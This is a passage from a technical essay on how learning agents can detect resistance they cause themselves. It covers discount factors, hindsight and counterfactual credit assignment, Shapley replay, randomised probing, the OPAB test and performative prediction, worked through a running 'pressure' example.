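The break-even discount factor is just above 0.93. An agent with a discount factor of 0.90 judges every unit of pressure worthwhile and raises its pressure to the maximum of 10. Once the delayed resistance has arrived, the agent is 4 a week worse off than with no pressure, yet every weekly decision still looks worthwhile to it.

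This isn't a mistake if the agent really is that impatient. But at 0.90 a week, it would value a result a year from now at less than half a percent of the same result today, and few organisations would describe their goals that way. A designer who chose 0.90 only to keep distant noise out of the learning has also changed what the agent is trying to achieve. A factor of 0.99 per step looks patient, but for an agent that takes one step a day it comes to about 0.932 a week, and pressure still comes out slightly ahead at that rate.

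A fixed horizon of three weeks hides all of the resistance, whatever the discount factor.

### Working backwards from the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues start with an outcome and estimate how much it raises or lowers the probability that the agent had taken a particular action. Suppose an agent presses hard in half of all weeks, chosen at random, and protests follow five weeks later in 60% of those cases and in 20% of the others. Then 75% of protests follow hard pressure. Dividing by the 50% of weeks in which the agent pressed hard gives a ratio of 1.5, so each protest counts 1.5 times against hard pressure. The same calculation gives 0.5 for gentle pressure. A public holiday that lowers results equally often after either action has a ratio of 1 for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The agent also learns from every protest about both the action it took and the one it didn't.

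The ratio depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the environment, so the agent has to relearn it as its behaviour changes. Schubert found that the learned estimate did not keep up well with these changes, although with perfect ratios the method could significantly outperform ordinary time-based credit on all his tasks.

More recent work has improved the method without removing this weakness. In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) built a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. The agent receives a random reward at every step until the last, when it gains 0.02 if its first action was right and loses 0.02 if it was wrong. The sum of the random rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.7. An earlier hindsight method, COCOA, learned this task much more slowly than their modified version, even when both had perfect hindsight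 ratios. COCOA still credited each action with the noisy reward that arrived at the same step. The researchers also found that ordinary methods with a critic remain preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action. Hindsight is most useful when many noisy steps separate the action from that feedback, as in the running example.

### Removing luck with hindsight

Mesnard and colleagues explain their approach with a football match. Alice plays badly, but her team wins because of a strong teammate, Megan, whom she has never met. An algorithm that credits everything Alice did for the win would encourage all her mistakes. Subtracting the result she expected beforehand doesn't help much, because she had no reason to expect more than an even chance of winning. After the match, she knows how good Megan is and can see that a team with Megan would probably have won anyway. Compared with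 that expectation, the win is almost no evidence that Alice played well.

Their method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment, therefore subtracts a baseline that uses information from after the action. The information must be independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent chose it. Megan's skill meets this condition because nothing Alice did on the pitch changed it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that such a baseline doesn't bias the direction in which the agent learns, and that the agent's estimate of an action's advantage is never noisier than with an ordinary baseline.

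In the running example, the ideal baseline would contain u for the seven weeks after the action. If the agent later learned enough about competitors, holidays and the economy to explain 90% of the variance of u, the number of trials of each kind would fall from 1,400 to 140.

It is hard to know which later events are luck. A rival's price cut may be a reply to the firm's own sales campaign, even if it looks like an outside event. If it is a reply and the firm includes it in the baseline, the firm fails to count part of the resistance it caused. An agent that put all the resistance it met into the baseline would remove every drawback of applying pressure from the comparison, which could then show only the immediate gain.

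Mesnard and colleagues suggest either choosing by hand information that people already know to be independent of the agent's action, or learning the information under a constraint that it reveals nothing about that action. The constraint may be hard to enforce when resistance builds up from many small acts. Each act might affect the later information too weakly for a test on limited data to detect, although together the acts caused most of it. They also give a more general formula that uses weights to correct the bias when the information does depend on the action, but the weights can add so much noise that the estimate is no better than before.

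*Learning What to Remember* (2026), which trains software to rewrite its memory while working through long documents, gives one measurement of the benefit. Later success depends partly on what the memory already held, much as an agent's results this month depend on resistance left over from earlier pressure. Subtracting a baseline for the memory before the rewrite reduced the variance of the learning signal by 24.9%, with a 95% interval from 6.4% to 42.6%. This reduction was measured at 261 points in 66 documents, before any training. Crediting rewrites with their later effects also preserved some that did harm at first but helped later.

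### Replaying the same luck

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay what happened with different actions but the same luck. One of their examples is a game that pays 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent takes a certain action. An agent that compares separate rounds has to detect a difference of 1 among swings of 100. If it can replay a round with the same coin toss and change only the action, the difference is exactly 1 every time.

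For a longer history, the method takes a recorded run, replaces some of its actions with alternatives drawn from a baseline policy (a rule for what the agent would otherwise have done), and simulates the run again. Wherever the replay is in the same situation and takes the same action as the original, it reuses the original outcome. The difference between the two runs' totals is the joint effect of the replaced actions. The method repeats this with different groups of actions to estimate how much each action contributed.

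It divides joint effects with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose a price rise and a new fee together drive away customers worth 12, but either alone would drive away none. Removing either would have prevented the whole loss, so testing them one at a time would attribute 12 to each, for a total of 24. The Shapley value attributes 6 to each.

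How much credit an action deserves depends on the baseline policy, just as the self-induced part of resistance depends on the alternative used for comparison. In one demonstration, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. With random behaviour as the baseline, nearly every step deserved similar credit. The steps after the door deserved almost none when the baseline was an agent that could already find its way but ignored walls.

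The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and continue from there with a different action. A chess program has one, but a firm can't return its customers to an earlier state. It would need a model of them, and errors in the model would cause errors in the credit assigned to each action.

Slow resistance creates a further problem, because the method draws fresh luck instead of reusing the old once the replay departs from the original history. In the running example, last week's pressure is part of this week's situation because the resistance it causes is still to come. Changing the pressure in week 0 would therefore put the replay in a different situation until week 6, and the noise would cancel only from week 7, when the effect is over. To get the exact answer of −0.4, the simulator would have to reuse the same u throughout, as the first section assumed. Li and colleagues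 also assume that luck at one step is independent of luck at the next, which rules out lasting outside changes such as a competitor opening across the road.

### How the methods compare in tests

Their main test separates skill from luck. The agent makes 100 choices, and the first selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last choice decides whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or nothing. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward whatever the agent does, so its average reward is about half of what it could earn by skill. The researchers also added random noise to every reward. They ran each method 50 times at each noise level and counted a run as successful if the agent settled on the right choices.

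Without noise, several older methods matched or beat the Shapley method. When the noise on each reward had a standard deviation of 3, the Shapley method did best and all the others got worse. Two standard algorithms failed at that level, REINFORCE, which credits an action with everything that follows, and PPO, a widely used method with a critic. Noise of this size adds up to a standard deviation of nearly 30 over the whole run, while choosing skill over luck is worth only about half a point. The plot extends to noise levels of 10, 30 and 100, but the text covers only 0 and 3.

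In a simpler test, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The Shapley method succeeded in all of its runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. Because of the replay, each training run of the Shapley method took twice as much simulation as a run of either other method, but it needed about a quarter as many runs as PPO.

Another test resembles the choice between pressure and restraint. The agent has to take up to 25 correct steps in a row before it is rewarded, and at every step it can stop and take a smaller reward. Only the Shapley method, combined with a scheme for revisiting important moments, succeeded on chains of more than 10 steps. But every method started with a recording of one perfect run, so none had to discover that restraint earns a larger reward. The Shapley method also lost its advantage when measured by total simulation,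 because it used 16 replays per run.

These results are good evidence that shared luck helps when noise is the main obstacle. However, Li and colleagues tested their method only on small artificial tasks built to isolate the problems it addresses, and left standard video-game and robotics benchmarks to future work. Independent comparisons are also scarce. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) proposes a rival method and describes hindsight, counterfactual and Shapley credit, but doesn't test its method against them.

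### When other agents' acts are hidden

All of these methods work less well when the agent never sees part of the cause. Malenfant and Richards studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), using a task with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key must then drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there. Malenfant and Richards call such unseen help a hidden gift.

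All nine algorithms tested, including several designed to assign credit among cooperating agents, ended up earning the shared reward less often than agents that acted at random. Most of the specialised ones almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key didn't help.

Telling each agent which action it had just taken helped. Because the agents had some memory, they could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. With this change, a basic learning algorithm did much better than chance, though its success varied widely, while the more elaborate algorithms tested still failed. In the running example, too, an agent that keeps no record of its past pressure cannot connect it with the resistance that arrives later.

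The value of dropping the key still depends on whether the other agent has learned to use it, which changes during training, so Malenfant and Richards added a correction to the learning rule. The version that used only the agent's own behaviour gave the steadiest results, but it required the agent to know in advance which part of its reward was shared. An agent that sees only total resistance doesn't have that information.

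The experiment was about hidden help in a very small world, so applying it to hidden opposition is an inference. If customers quietly warn each other about a firm, the firm doesn't see the warnings or know when they began. The same action may then have different consequences from one month to the next, for reasons that don't appear in the firm's data.

### Reactions that arrive after training ends

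Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and assumes that actions in one episode don't affect rewards in another. So the learner never treats a reaction that comes after an episode ends as a consequence of its actions in that episode. No method of assigning credit can overcome this, because such methods can only divide up the rewards they are given.

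Suppose the agent in the running example trains in four-week episodes. Within an episode, every unit of pressure brings a gain of 1 and no resistance. More episodes, less noise or a perfect simulator of those four weeks would only make the agent more certain that pressure works.

If the episodes follow one another in the same environment, the resistance arrives in a later episode, where it looks like a bad start. Nothing the agent does in that episode caused it, so it meets the condition for a baseline in Counterfactual Credit Assignment, and the method would correctly treat it as luck and remove it. The agent might face 11.2 of self-induced resistance every week and never count any of it against the pressure it applies.

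Longer episodes reduce the problem but don't remove it from the final weeks. In a 52-week episode, pressure in the last four weeks still carries no penalty, and pressure in the week before them carries a penalty of only 0.5. An agent that can tell how much time is left would learn to hold back for most of the year and press hard in the last five weeks. To measure the full penalty, the agent has to compare whole courses of action, including how the environment would have reacted to each, as policy regret does.

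*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to do without fixed episodes. His learner decides when to evaluate its strategy, and undoes recent changes if its average reward since making them is lower than its lifetime average. This lets it wait longer for slow effects. But if rewards fall steadily for outside reasons, every change looks like a failure, so the learner can't learn anything.

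Lags outside a laboratory can be much longer than those in the running example. In a 2026 incident involving a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, the access took place in June. The company concerned discovered it in August and told the government in September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. These dates suggest that an agent whose training episode had ended in June would have learned nothing from the discovery, the disclosure or the hearing. Someone would have had to convey these consequences to it, for instance by penalising similar conduct in a later round of training.

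## Testing by deliberately varying one's own actions

The clerical error that raised an agent's pressure was informative because it had nothing to do with outside conditions. Instead of waiting for such an error, an agent can toss a coin each period and press slightly harder after heads and slightly less hard after tails. A deliberate variation made to measure the reaction is called a probe.

### Why a coin toss removes confounding

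Take the agent from the section on past records, whose pressure follows outside conditions by the rule a = k·u + e. Suppose it goes on reacting as before but adds a random amount ν, which is half a unit up or down depending on the coin. Each period lasts long enough for the whole reaction to arrive, so R is still 1.4a + u, which now works out as

R = (1.4k + 1)·u + 1.4e + 1.4ν

The analyst regresses R on ν instead of on a. The slope is 1.4 plus a term that depends on the covariance between ν and everything else that affects R. A coin toss has no connection with a competitor's plans, the budget calendar or the agent's worries, so that covariance is zero except by chance. The slope therefore averages 1.4 whatever the value of k, even for the agent with k = −0.5, whose ordinary records made a losing strategy look profitable. The method works even if the analyst can't list the outside factors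 and the agent doesn't know why it usually acts as it does.

Chance can still distort the results of a short test. Six of ten heads might fall in periods when a rival was cutting prices, and the analyst would then blame the extra pressure for customers lost to the rival. Unlike confounding bias, this error shrinks as the test goes on, and the analyst can calculate its likely size.

The agent also has to follow the result of each coin flip. If it ignores the result whenever conditions look dangerous, and the analyst discards those periods, high pressure is again correlated with calm conditions in the remaining data.

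### Adding noise to a live predictor

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) developed this idea for software that makes predictions inside a search engine. Its deliberately simple example is a classifier that predicts whether a search result is news and has learned that news gets a lot of clicks. The search engine displays results labeled as news more prominently, which brings them more clicks, and the clicks raise the classifier's next prediction. In a large company, many classifiers feed into one another and nobody knows every route by which a prediction can affect later ones, so engineers can't find the feedback by switching off each route in turn and seeing what changes.

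They define feedback as the difference between two predictions. One is the model's next prediction, given that it published its current one. The other is the prediction it would have made if it had never published anything and so had never affected its environment. This is a difference in potential outcomes, like Holland's causal effect.

A system that publishes predictions can estimate how much they feed back into its later predictions by adding a small random amount to each one before publishing it, then regressing the next prediction on that amount. The noise can affect the next prediction only through the environment's reaction to the published one, so any relationship beyond chance is feedback. A positive slope means the predictions tend to confirm themselves. A negative slope suggests what *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a self-negating loop, in which people react in ways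 that prevent the predicted outcome.

When feedback is proportional to the prediction and the cases are independent, the slope has

standard error = natural spread / (probe spread × √n)

The natural spread is the standard deviation of the next prediction without added noise, the probe spread is the standard deviation of the added noise, and n is the number of cases. Doubling the probe spread or quadrupling n halves the error.

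Wager and colleagues also reduce the natural spread by subtracting the part they could have predicted anyway, since tomorrow's prediction usually resembles today's. If today's prediction accounts for three quarters of the variance in tomorrow's, removing that part halves the natural spread, and the test needs only a quarter as many cases. They also extend the method to nonlinear feedback, such as when a prediction has no effect until it crosses the threshold for showing a result.

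Their pilot study used a classifier running in a search engine, but they did not observe feedback in live use. They took about 100,000 historical records, fitted the classifier on half of them, and wrote artificial feedback into the other half. About half a dozen rules raised a feature of a record by a random amount if that feature was high and the published prediction was positive. They then simulated five periods, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step.

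The estimate recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. The test was fairly demanding because the artificial rules broke the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction, but the researchers made it easier by specifying where to look for a jump. The study shows that the calculation can work on realistic data. It gives no evidence about how much feedback the search engine really had, or about reactions missing from the artificial rules.

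An agent can't measure a constant level of feedback by adding noise to its actions. Suppose a firm's staff put up 2 units of resistance merely because the firm monitors them, however lightly. Those 2 units are present at a monitoring pressure of 7.5 and at 8.5, so they cancel out when the firm compares the two. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero, a choice they admit is rather arbitrary. To measure the constant, the firm would have to stop monitoring altogether.

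### Self-caused is cheaper to show than self-defeating

The standard-error formula can be used to work out how long the agent in the running example would need to test. If the agent otherwise holds its pressure steady, the natural spread is just the spread of outside change, which is 2. Its probes of half a unit up or down have a spread of 0.5, so the standard error is 4/√n, where n is the number of independent periods in which the reaction has fully arrived.

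Researchers often plan a test so that it has an 80% chance of finding a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The true effect must then be about 2.8 standard errors away from the value the agent wants to rule out. To show that it causes any resistance at all, the agent has to rule out zero, which is 1.4 away:

n = (2.8 × 4 / 1.4)² = 64

To show that the strategy defeats itself, it has to rule out 1, because each unit of pressure also brings a gain of 1. The distance is now only 0.4:

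n = (2.8 × 4 / 0.4)² = 784

So the second test takes about 12 times as long as the first. After 64 periods, a typical 95% interval for the effect would run from about 0.4 to 2.4, so the agent would know that it was causing resistance but not whether the resistance outweighed the gain. After 784 periods, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 1.7.

| Probe spread | Periods to show that pressure causes resistance | Periods to show that resistance exceeds the gain |
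|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 256 | 3,136 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 784 |
| 1 | 16 | 196 |

These 784 periods, half of them at each level, are far fewer than the 1,400 trials of each kind needed in the previous section, even though that calculation was for a lower level of certainty. Fewer are needed because the agent now holds each level until resistance settles and then measures once, with a seventh of the noise. In the earlier test, it changed its pressure for one week and added up seven weeks of noisy results. But if a period lasts seven weeks, 64 periods still take more than eight years, and 784 take over a century.

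An agent that forecasts outside change well can lower both figures. If what it knew before each toss explains three quarters of the variance in that change, they fall to 16 and 196. The forecasts should only use information that the probe can't have affected, for the same reason that applied to Mesnard and colleagues' baselines.

Probes between 7.5 and 8.5 measure the reaction to small changes around 8, so the agent would also have to be careful about applying the result to larger changes. In the running example, the coefficient is the same at every level, so the result also holds for a cut to zero. If resistance instead stayed low until pressure passed 7 and then rose steeply, the same probes would show that the agent should ease off a little, but they would exaggerate the benefit of stopping completely.

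### Assigning predictions at random

Some actions can't be varied in size, such as a lender's decision to approve or reject an applicant. For these, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). Outcome performativity is the effect in the earlier loan example, where predicting a default made it more likely.

OPAB tests whether predictions affect outcomes. It gives each case one of two predictions by coin toss, waits for the outcomes, and applies a standard statistical test, usually chi-squared, to see whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Comparing the applicants a lender approved with those it refused would not show whether the lender's decisions had any effect, because a good lender separates applicants whose outcomes would have differed anyway. OPAB needs no trained model, so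 an organisation can run it while still collecting data.

Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the number of cases needed in each group. If the outcome occurs at a rate of α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, then

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is the threshold for a significant result, 3.841 at the 5% level. Rates of 20% and 30% need about 144 cases per group. Rates of 20% and 22% need about 3,190, because the squared difference in the denominator is 25 times smaller.

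They present these figures as the minimum for reliable detection, but a test of this size misses the effect about half the time. Their derivation takes the average number of outcomes expected in each group and finds the N at which those averages would just reach the threshold, but real counts fall below their averages about as often as above them. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many cases, about 294 per group in the first example and 6,510 in the second.

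The formula also shows which differences a given number of cases can't detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of outcome rates that would take more cases to tell apart than the tester has. With 1,000 cases per group and a rate of 20% after one prediction, the region covers rates from about 16.6% to 23.6% after the other. A tester who finds no difference can conclude that the effect is probably not much larger than that, but not that there is no effect. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group weren't enough when the two rates were very close.

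A null result can also be wrong because opposing effects cancel out. Suppose a gloomy prediction discourages half the pupils in a school, cutting their pass rate from 60% to 40%, but motivates the other half, raising their rate from 40% to 60%. The overall rate stays at 50%, so a test of the average finds no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that OPAB can detect performativity in such settings but can't rule it out. They also don't consider outcomes that take a long time to appear.

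Gower-Winter and Krempl found no public dataset built to study the question, so they used the Open Bandits data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop. For some visits, the site had randomly chosen where on the page to show each recommended item. They treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position made a significant difference to clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

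They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size to see how often OPAB would reach the same verdict. In the men's data, it detected an effect in 52% of the samples of 100,000 and 9% of the samples of 10,000. The tiny effect and the scarcity of clicks both made detection harder. When the researchers discarded most of the visits without clicks, so that the two outcomes were equally common, OPAB detected the effect in 23% of samples of just 1,000.

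The case study illustrates well how easily a small effect goes unnoticed, but it is weaker evidence of how often OPAB is right. The men's data count as performative only because the same test gave a positive result on the full set. The women's data serve as the example with no effect, although a p-value of 0.87 doesn't establish that there is none. Also, an item's position on a page is not really a prediction about the shopper.

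### Doing nothing as a test

An agent could stop its activity altogether to measure the constant part of the resistance, which small variations miss. Animals face a similar problem whenever they move. A man who shakes a branch feels much the same thing in his hand as a man who holds a branch while the wind shakes it. In 1954, the biologist Erich von Holst called sensations that an animal causes itself reafference, and those with an outside cause exafference.

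Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, describe an early experiment. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns to compensate for the motion it sees, but it doesn't do this when its own walking produces the equivalent motion. When experimenters rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of its eyes, it began to spin as soon as it moved by itself. The usual explanation is that the brain uses a copy of each command to the muscles to predict what the movement will feel like, and attributes any mismatch to the outside world.

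This doesn't explain how the brain learned to make the prediction when it has only ever received the two kinds of sensation mixed together. Robots can get it wrong. Wilkins and Stathis describe a two-legged robot that learned to predict the effects of its movements on a flat surface but treated the pull of gravity as one of those effects, so it would fall over on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

One solution is to include doing nothing among the agent's possible actions. The self-caused effect of any other action is the expected next observation after taking it, minus the expected next observation after doing nothing in the same situation. A neural network is trained to predict the total change that follows each action, including doing nothing. Subtracting the prediction for doing nothing from the prediction for another action gives an estimate of that action's self-caused effect.

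The method worked in three simulated environments. In one, the agent pushed a cart to balance a pole, and the network correctly attributed the effect of gravity to the outside world. In an old video game, it separated the movements of a chicken crossing a road from those of the traffic. In the third, the agent turned its head while standing on a platform that also turned. The network recovered both rotations even when they cancelled out and the view barely changed, although the platform's colour helped by indicating which way the platform was about to turn.

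Wilkins and Stathis look only one step ahead, so their method is unsuitable for delayed resistance as it stands. In the cart example, speed left over from the agent's own earlier pushes counts as an outside effect. The agent in the running example would make the same mistake if it paused for a week. As the first section showed, old resistance keeps arriving after a cut, so a one-step comparison would class it as outside change, and pressure would appear to bring only gains. Wilkins and Stathis suggest comparing longer sequences in which the agent does nothing after its first action, but leave this to future work.

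Corcoll and Vicente argued that doing nothing (the null action) makes a poor baseline because it still has effects. Wilkins and Stathis call this objection a conceptual oversight, because they define whatever follows the null action as belonging to the environment.

That convention is reasonable for a cart, where doing nothing means applying no force, but much less so for an agent that other people depend on. If a nurse stops giving a diabetic patient insulin, she does nothing in the sense of expending the least effort, so the convention would attribute the patient's collapse to the environment. Yet the patient would not have collapsed if she had given the injection, so compared with injecting, she caused the collapse. Corcoll and Vicente are right about cases like hers, but their objection is much weaker once the agent states which actions it is comparing, because a comparison between injecting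 and not injecting is sound whichever of the two is called inaction.

It isn't always obvious what doing nothing would be. For the agent in the running example, it could mean setting pressure to zero or leaving it at 8 without thinking about it, and how much resistance counts as self-caused depends on which baseline is chosen. Wager and colleagues chose not to switch their predictor off for a similar reason. Other software depended on its output, and it might not have been clear how the system should behave without it.

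People may also react to the pause itself. If a factory that has always held surprise inspections goes a month without one, some workers will relax and others will suspect that something worse is coming. The manager learns how workers behave when inspections stop without explanation, but little about how they would behave if there had never been any.

### Tests on real users, and reactions they miss

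Pandora, an internet radio service that interrupts music with advertisements, ran the largest test in these sources of how people respond to pressure. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that the company randomly divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and kept them there for 21 months. The group with the most advertising heard more than twice as much as the group with the least. A seminar abstract published by the Toulouse School of Economics (2019) states that listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a month-long experiment would have suggested. A month-long test would therefore have missed two thirds of the resistance. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, in which listening took over a year to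 settle after a change in advertising.

Somebody judging an agent can sometimes run this kind of test without the agent's help. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much a search engine can redirect people by rearranging a page, using a browser extension that randomly altered the results each time a participant searched. Over five months, the extension recorded about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half.

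The extension changed only what its own users saw. If Google made the same change for everyone, websites might redesign their pages or buy more advertising, and the experiment couldn't have detected those reactions. The same weakness affects every test that treats a few people differently while everything else stays the same.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) illustrates the problem with an example about university tuition from the economist James Heckman and colleagues. A government subsidises a few hundred randomly chosen school leavers, and many more of them enrol than in the comparison group. But if it subsidised everyone, the number of graduates would rise, the extra pay that graduates earn would fall, and university would become less attractive. The small trial can't show this because a few hundred students don't affect wages. Heckman and colleagues discuss a case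 in which ignoring the effect would make the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

A small test may not provoke the resistance the agent is trying to detect. A firm that raises prices for 1% of its customers can see how many of them leave, but not the new competitor, newspaper campaign or regulator's inquiry that might follow if it raised prices for everybody. The same objection applies to Lyall's comparison of Chechen villages.

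One remedy is to randomise whole groups that interact little with each other, such as countries, but this greatly reduces the sample size. Wager and Xu point out that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries would then have a sample of 100. The agent in the running example treats its whole environment as one group. It changes the pressure on everything at once, so its probes capture shared reactions, but it gets only one observation per period.

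Wager and Xu propose a cheaper method for markets in which people affect one another only through some overall quantity. In their main example, a platform that pays many suppliers raises or lowers each supplier's rate by a tiny random amount, too little to change the market as a whole, and measures how suppliers respond. The platform then uses a mathematical model to calculate what would happen if every rate rose together and more suppliers had to share the same demand. They show that this gives accurate answers when the number of suppliers is very large. But the model has to include the market-wide reaction, because the tiny changes never produce one. Such a reaction is easier to model for drivers competing for passengers than for opposition that spreads through friendships and the press.

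### What probing costs

The agent in the running example can probe around a pressure of 8 without worsening its average result. Its results change linearly with pressure, so the losses from pressing harder on heads are offset on average by the gains from pressing less on tails. Most systems don't respond linearly. For example, if a predictor is already accurate, noise in either direction makes it less accurate.

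Wager and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off, using squared error. Ignoring linear feedback of strength β adds an error of β² times the average squared prediction. Measuring and correcting it adds the variance of the estimate of β times the average squared prediction, plus the variance of the added noise. More noise improves the estimate but also adds error directly. They leave the best amount of noise as an open problem, but it can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose the average squared prediction and the natural variance are both 4, and there are 100 cases. The best noise then has a variance of 0.4, and measuring and correcting adds a total error of 0.8 per case. Ignoring feedback of 0.3 would add only 0.36, so the agent would do better not to look for it. With 10,000 cases, measuring and correcting adds only 0.08, so it is worthwhile.

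The harm from such tests often falls on other people. According to Quartz, Pandora's experiment included nearly 35 million of its 80 million active users, and some of them heard extra advertisements for almost two years. Extra advertisements are a nuisance, but refusing loans by coin toss could bankrupt sound businesses, and assigning patients at random to palliative care instead of treatment could kill them. Lyall could estimate the effect of shelling only because the Russian army had fired at villages more or less at random, and no researcher could justify shelling villages to collect data.

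Smaller probes don't always reduce the total harm, because they have to continue for longer. In the running example, the agent needs 64 periods at a spread of 0.5, or 16 periods at a spread of 1, to show that it causes the resistance. If harm grows with the square of the probe, the total is the same either way. If harm grows in proportion to the probe, the smaller probes do twice as much in total, though less in each period. Smaller probes do less total harm only when harm rises more steeply than the square, for example when people can absorb small changes without injury but large ones ruin them.

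If the limit on probe size is strict enough, the agent cannot get an answer in practice. At a spread of 0.1, it would need 1,600 periods to show that it causes any resistance and 19,600 to show that its strategy is self-defeating. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that where an effect is subtle and testing is costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a predictive model unless some other method can detect the effect. They add that methods which avoid intervention tend to need even more data. For systems already in use, conditions also change while the test is running. CheckerBoard detection, described in the next section, is meant to address this problem.

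## Separating self-induced drift from outside drift

The world changes during a test that lasts for years. In machine learning, distribution shift, or drift, is a change over time in the process that generates a learner's data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives two examples from hospitals. An ageing population changes who needs treatment, whatever software the hospital uses, which is outside drift. Software that ranks patients by urgency can also change who turns up, and that drift is self-induced. A hospital that notices only that its patients are different this year can't tell which kind of drift has occurred.

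### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave self-induced drift a mathematical form that most later work uses. A model has parameters θ, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) stands for the distribution of data that appears once somebody puts that model to use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ. If it isn't, the quantity that matters is the performative risk:

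PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data this model brings about. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it brings about is at least as low as any other model's loss on the data that other model would bring about.

"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the feedback. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A model trained before any predictions are published has a θ of 0.2. Publishing its predictions moves the true coefficient to 0.24, so retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually settles at the stable value of 0.25. The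 optimal value is 0.33. At that value the model predicts heads 83% of the time when X is +1, although the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. This exaggeration reduces the model's overall error because bolder predictions make the coin more predictable.

Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of the loss. If the data react too strongly or the loss has no curvature, retraining can swing between two extremes forever. Every stable point also provably lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data.

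### The stable point can be the worst one

Suppose the agent in the running example treats resistance as unaffected by its own actions. Its result is 10 + a − R, so with R fixed, each extra unit of pressure appears to raise the result by 1. The agent raises its pressure to the limit of 10. Six weeks later, resistance has reached 14 + u and the result has fallen to 6 − u. The agent reconsiders, takes the new resistance as given, and again finds that no lower pressure would do better, so it has reached a stable point.

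With no pressure, its result would have been 10 − u. Any steady pressure gives 10 − 0.4a − u in the long run, so the stable point is the worst steady pressure the agent could have chosen. (The gap of 4 a week is its policy regret there, a measure that the next section develops.)

The theorem that stable and optimal points lie close together puts no limit on the gap here, because the agent's gain is linear in its pressure, so γ is zero. Suppose the effort of pressing also reduces the agent's gain by 0.25a² a week, which makes γ equal to 0.5. An agent that takes resistance as given now stops at a pressure of 2 and ends up with 8.2 − u. The optimum is still no pressure, with a result of 10 − u. The curvature has reduced the damage, but the agent still presses when it shouldn't. The theorem guarantees only that the two pressures differ by at most 5.6.

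Once the agent has settled at 10, its self-induced resistance stays at 14 and only u still changes. If the agent looks for the effects of its actions among recent changes, it will therefore find only outside change. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of retraining a model from the effect of having deployed it at all. At a stable point the retraining effect is about zero, but the deployment effect can be large, as it is for this agent. The paper notes that Perdomo and colleagues can't define the deployment effect because they leave out the case in which nobody deploys a model.

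An agent can confirm that it has reached a stable point using only its current data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that confirming an optimum requires comparing every candidate model on the data that each would bring about. The agent at 10 would therefore have to find out how much resistance it would meet at pressures it no longer applies.

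### When outside change is mixed in

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model brings about the same data whenever anyone deploys it, which rules out outside drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, drop this assumption. In their framework, the data in round t come from a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t

P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't affect and that may change from round to round. The weight α_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the data that comes from P_t. The rest comes from the population that reacts to the model.

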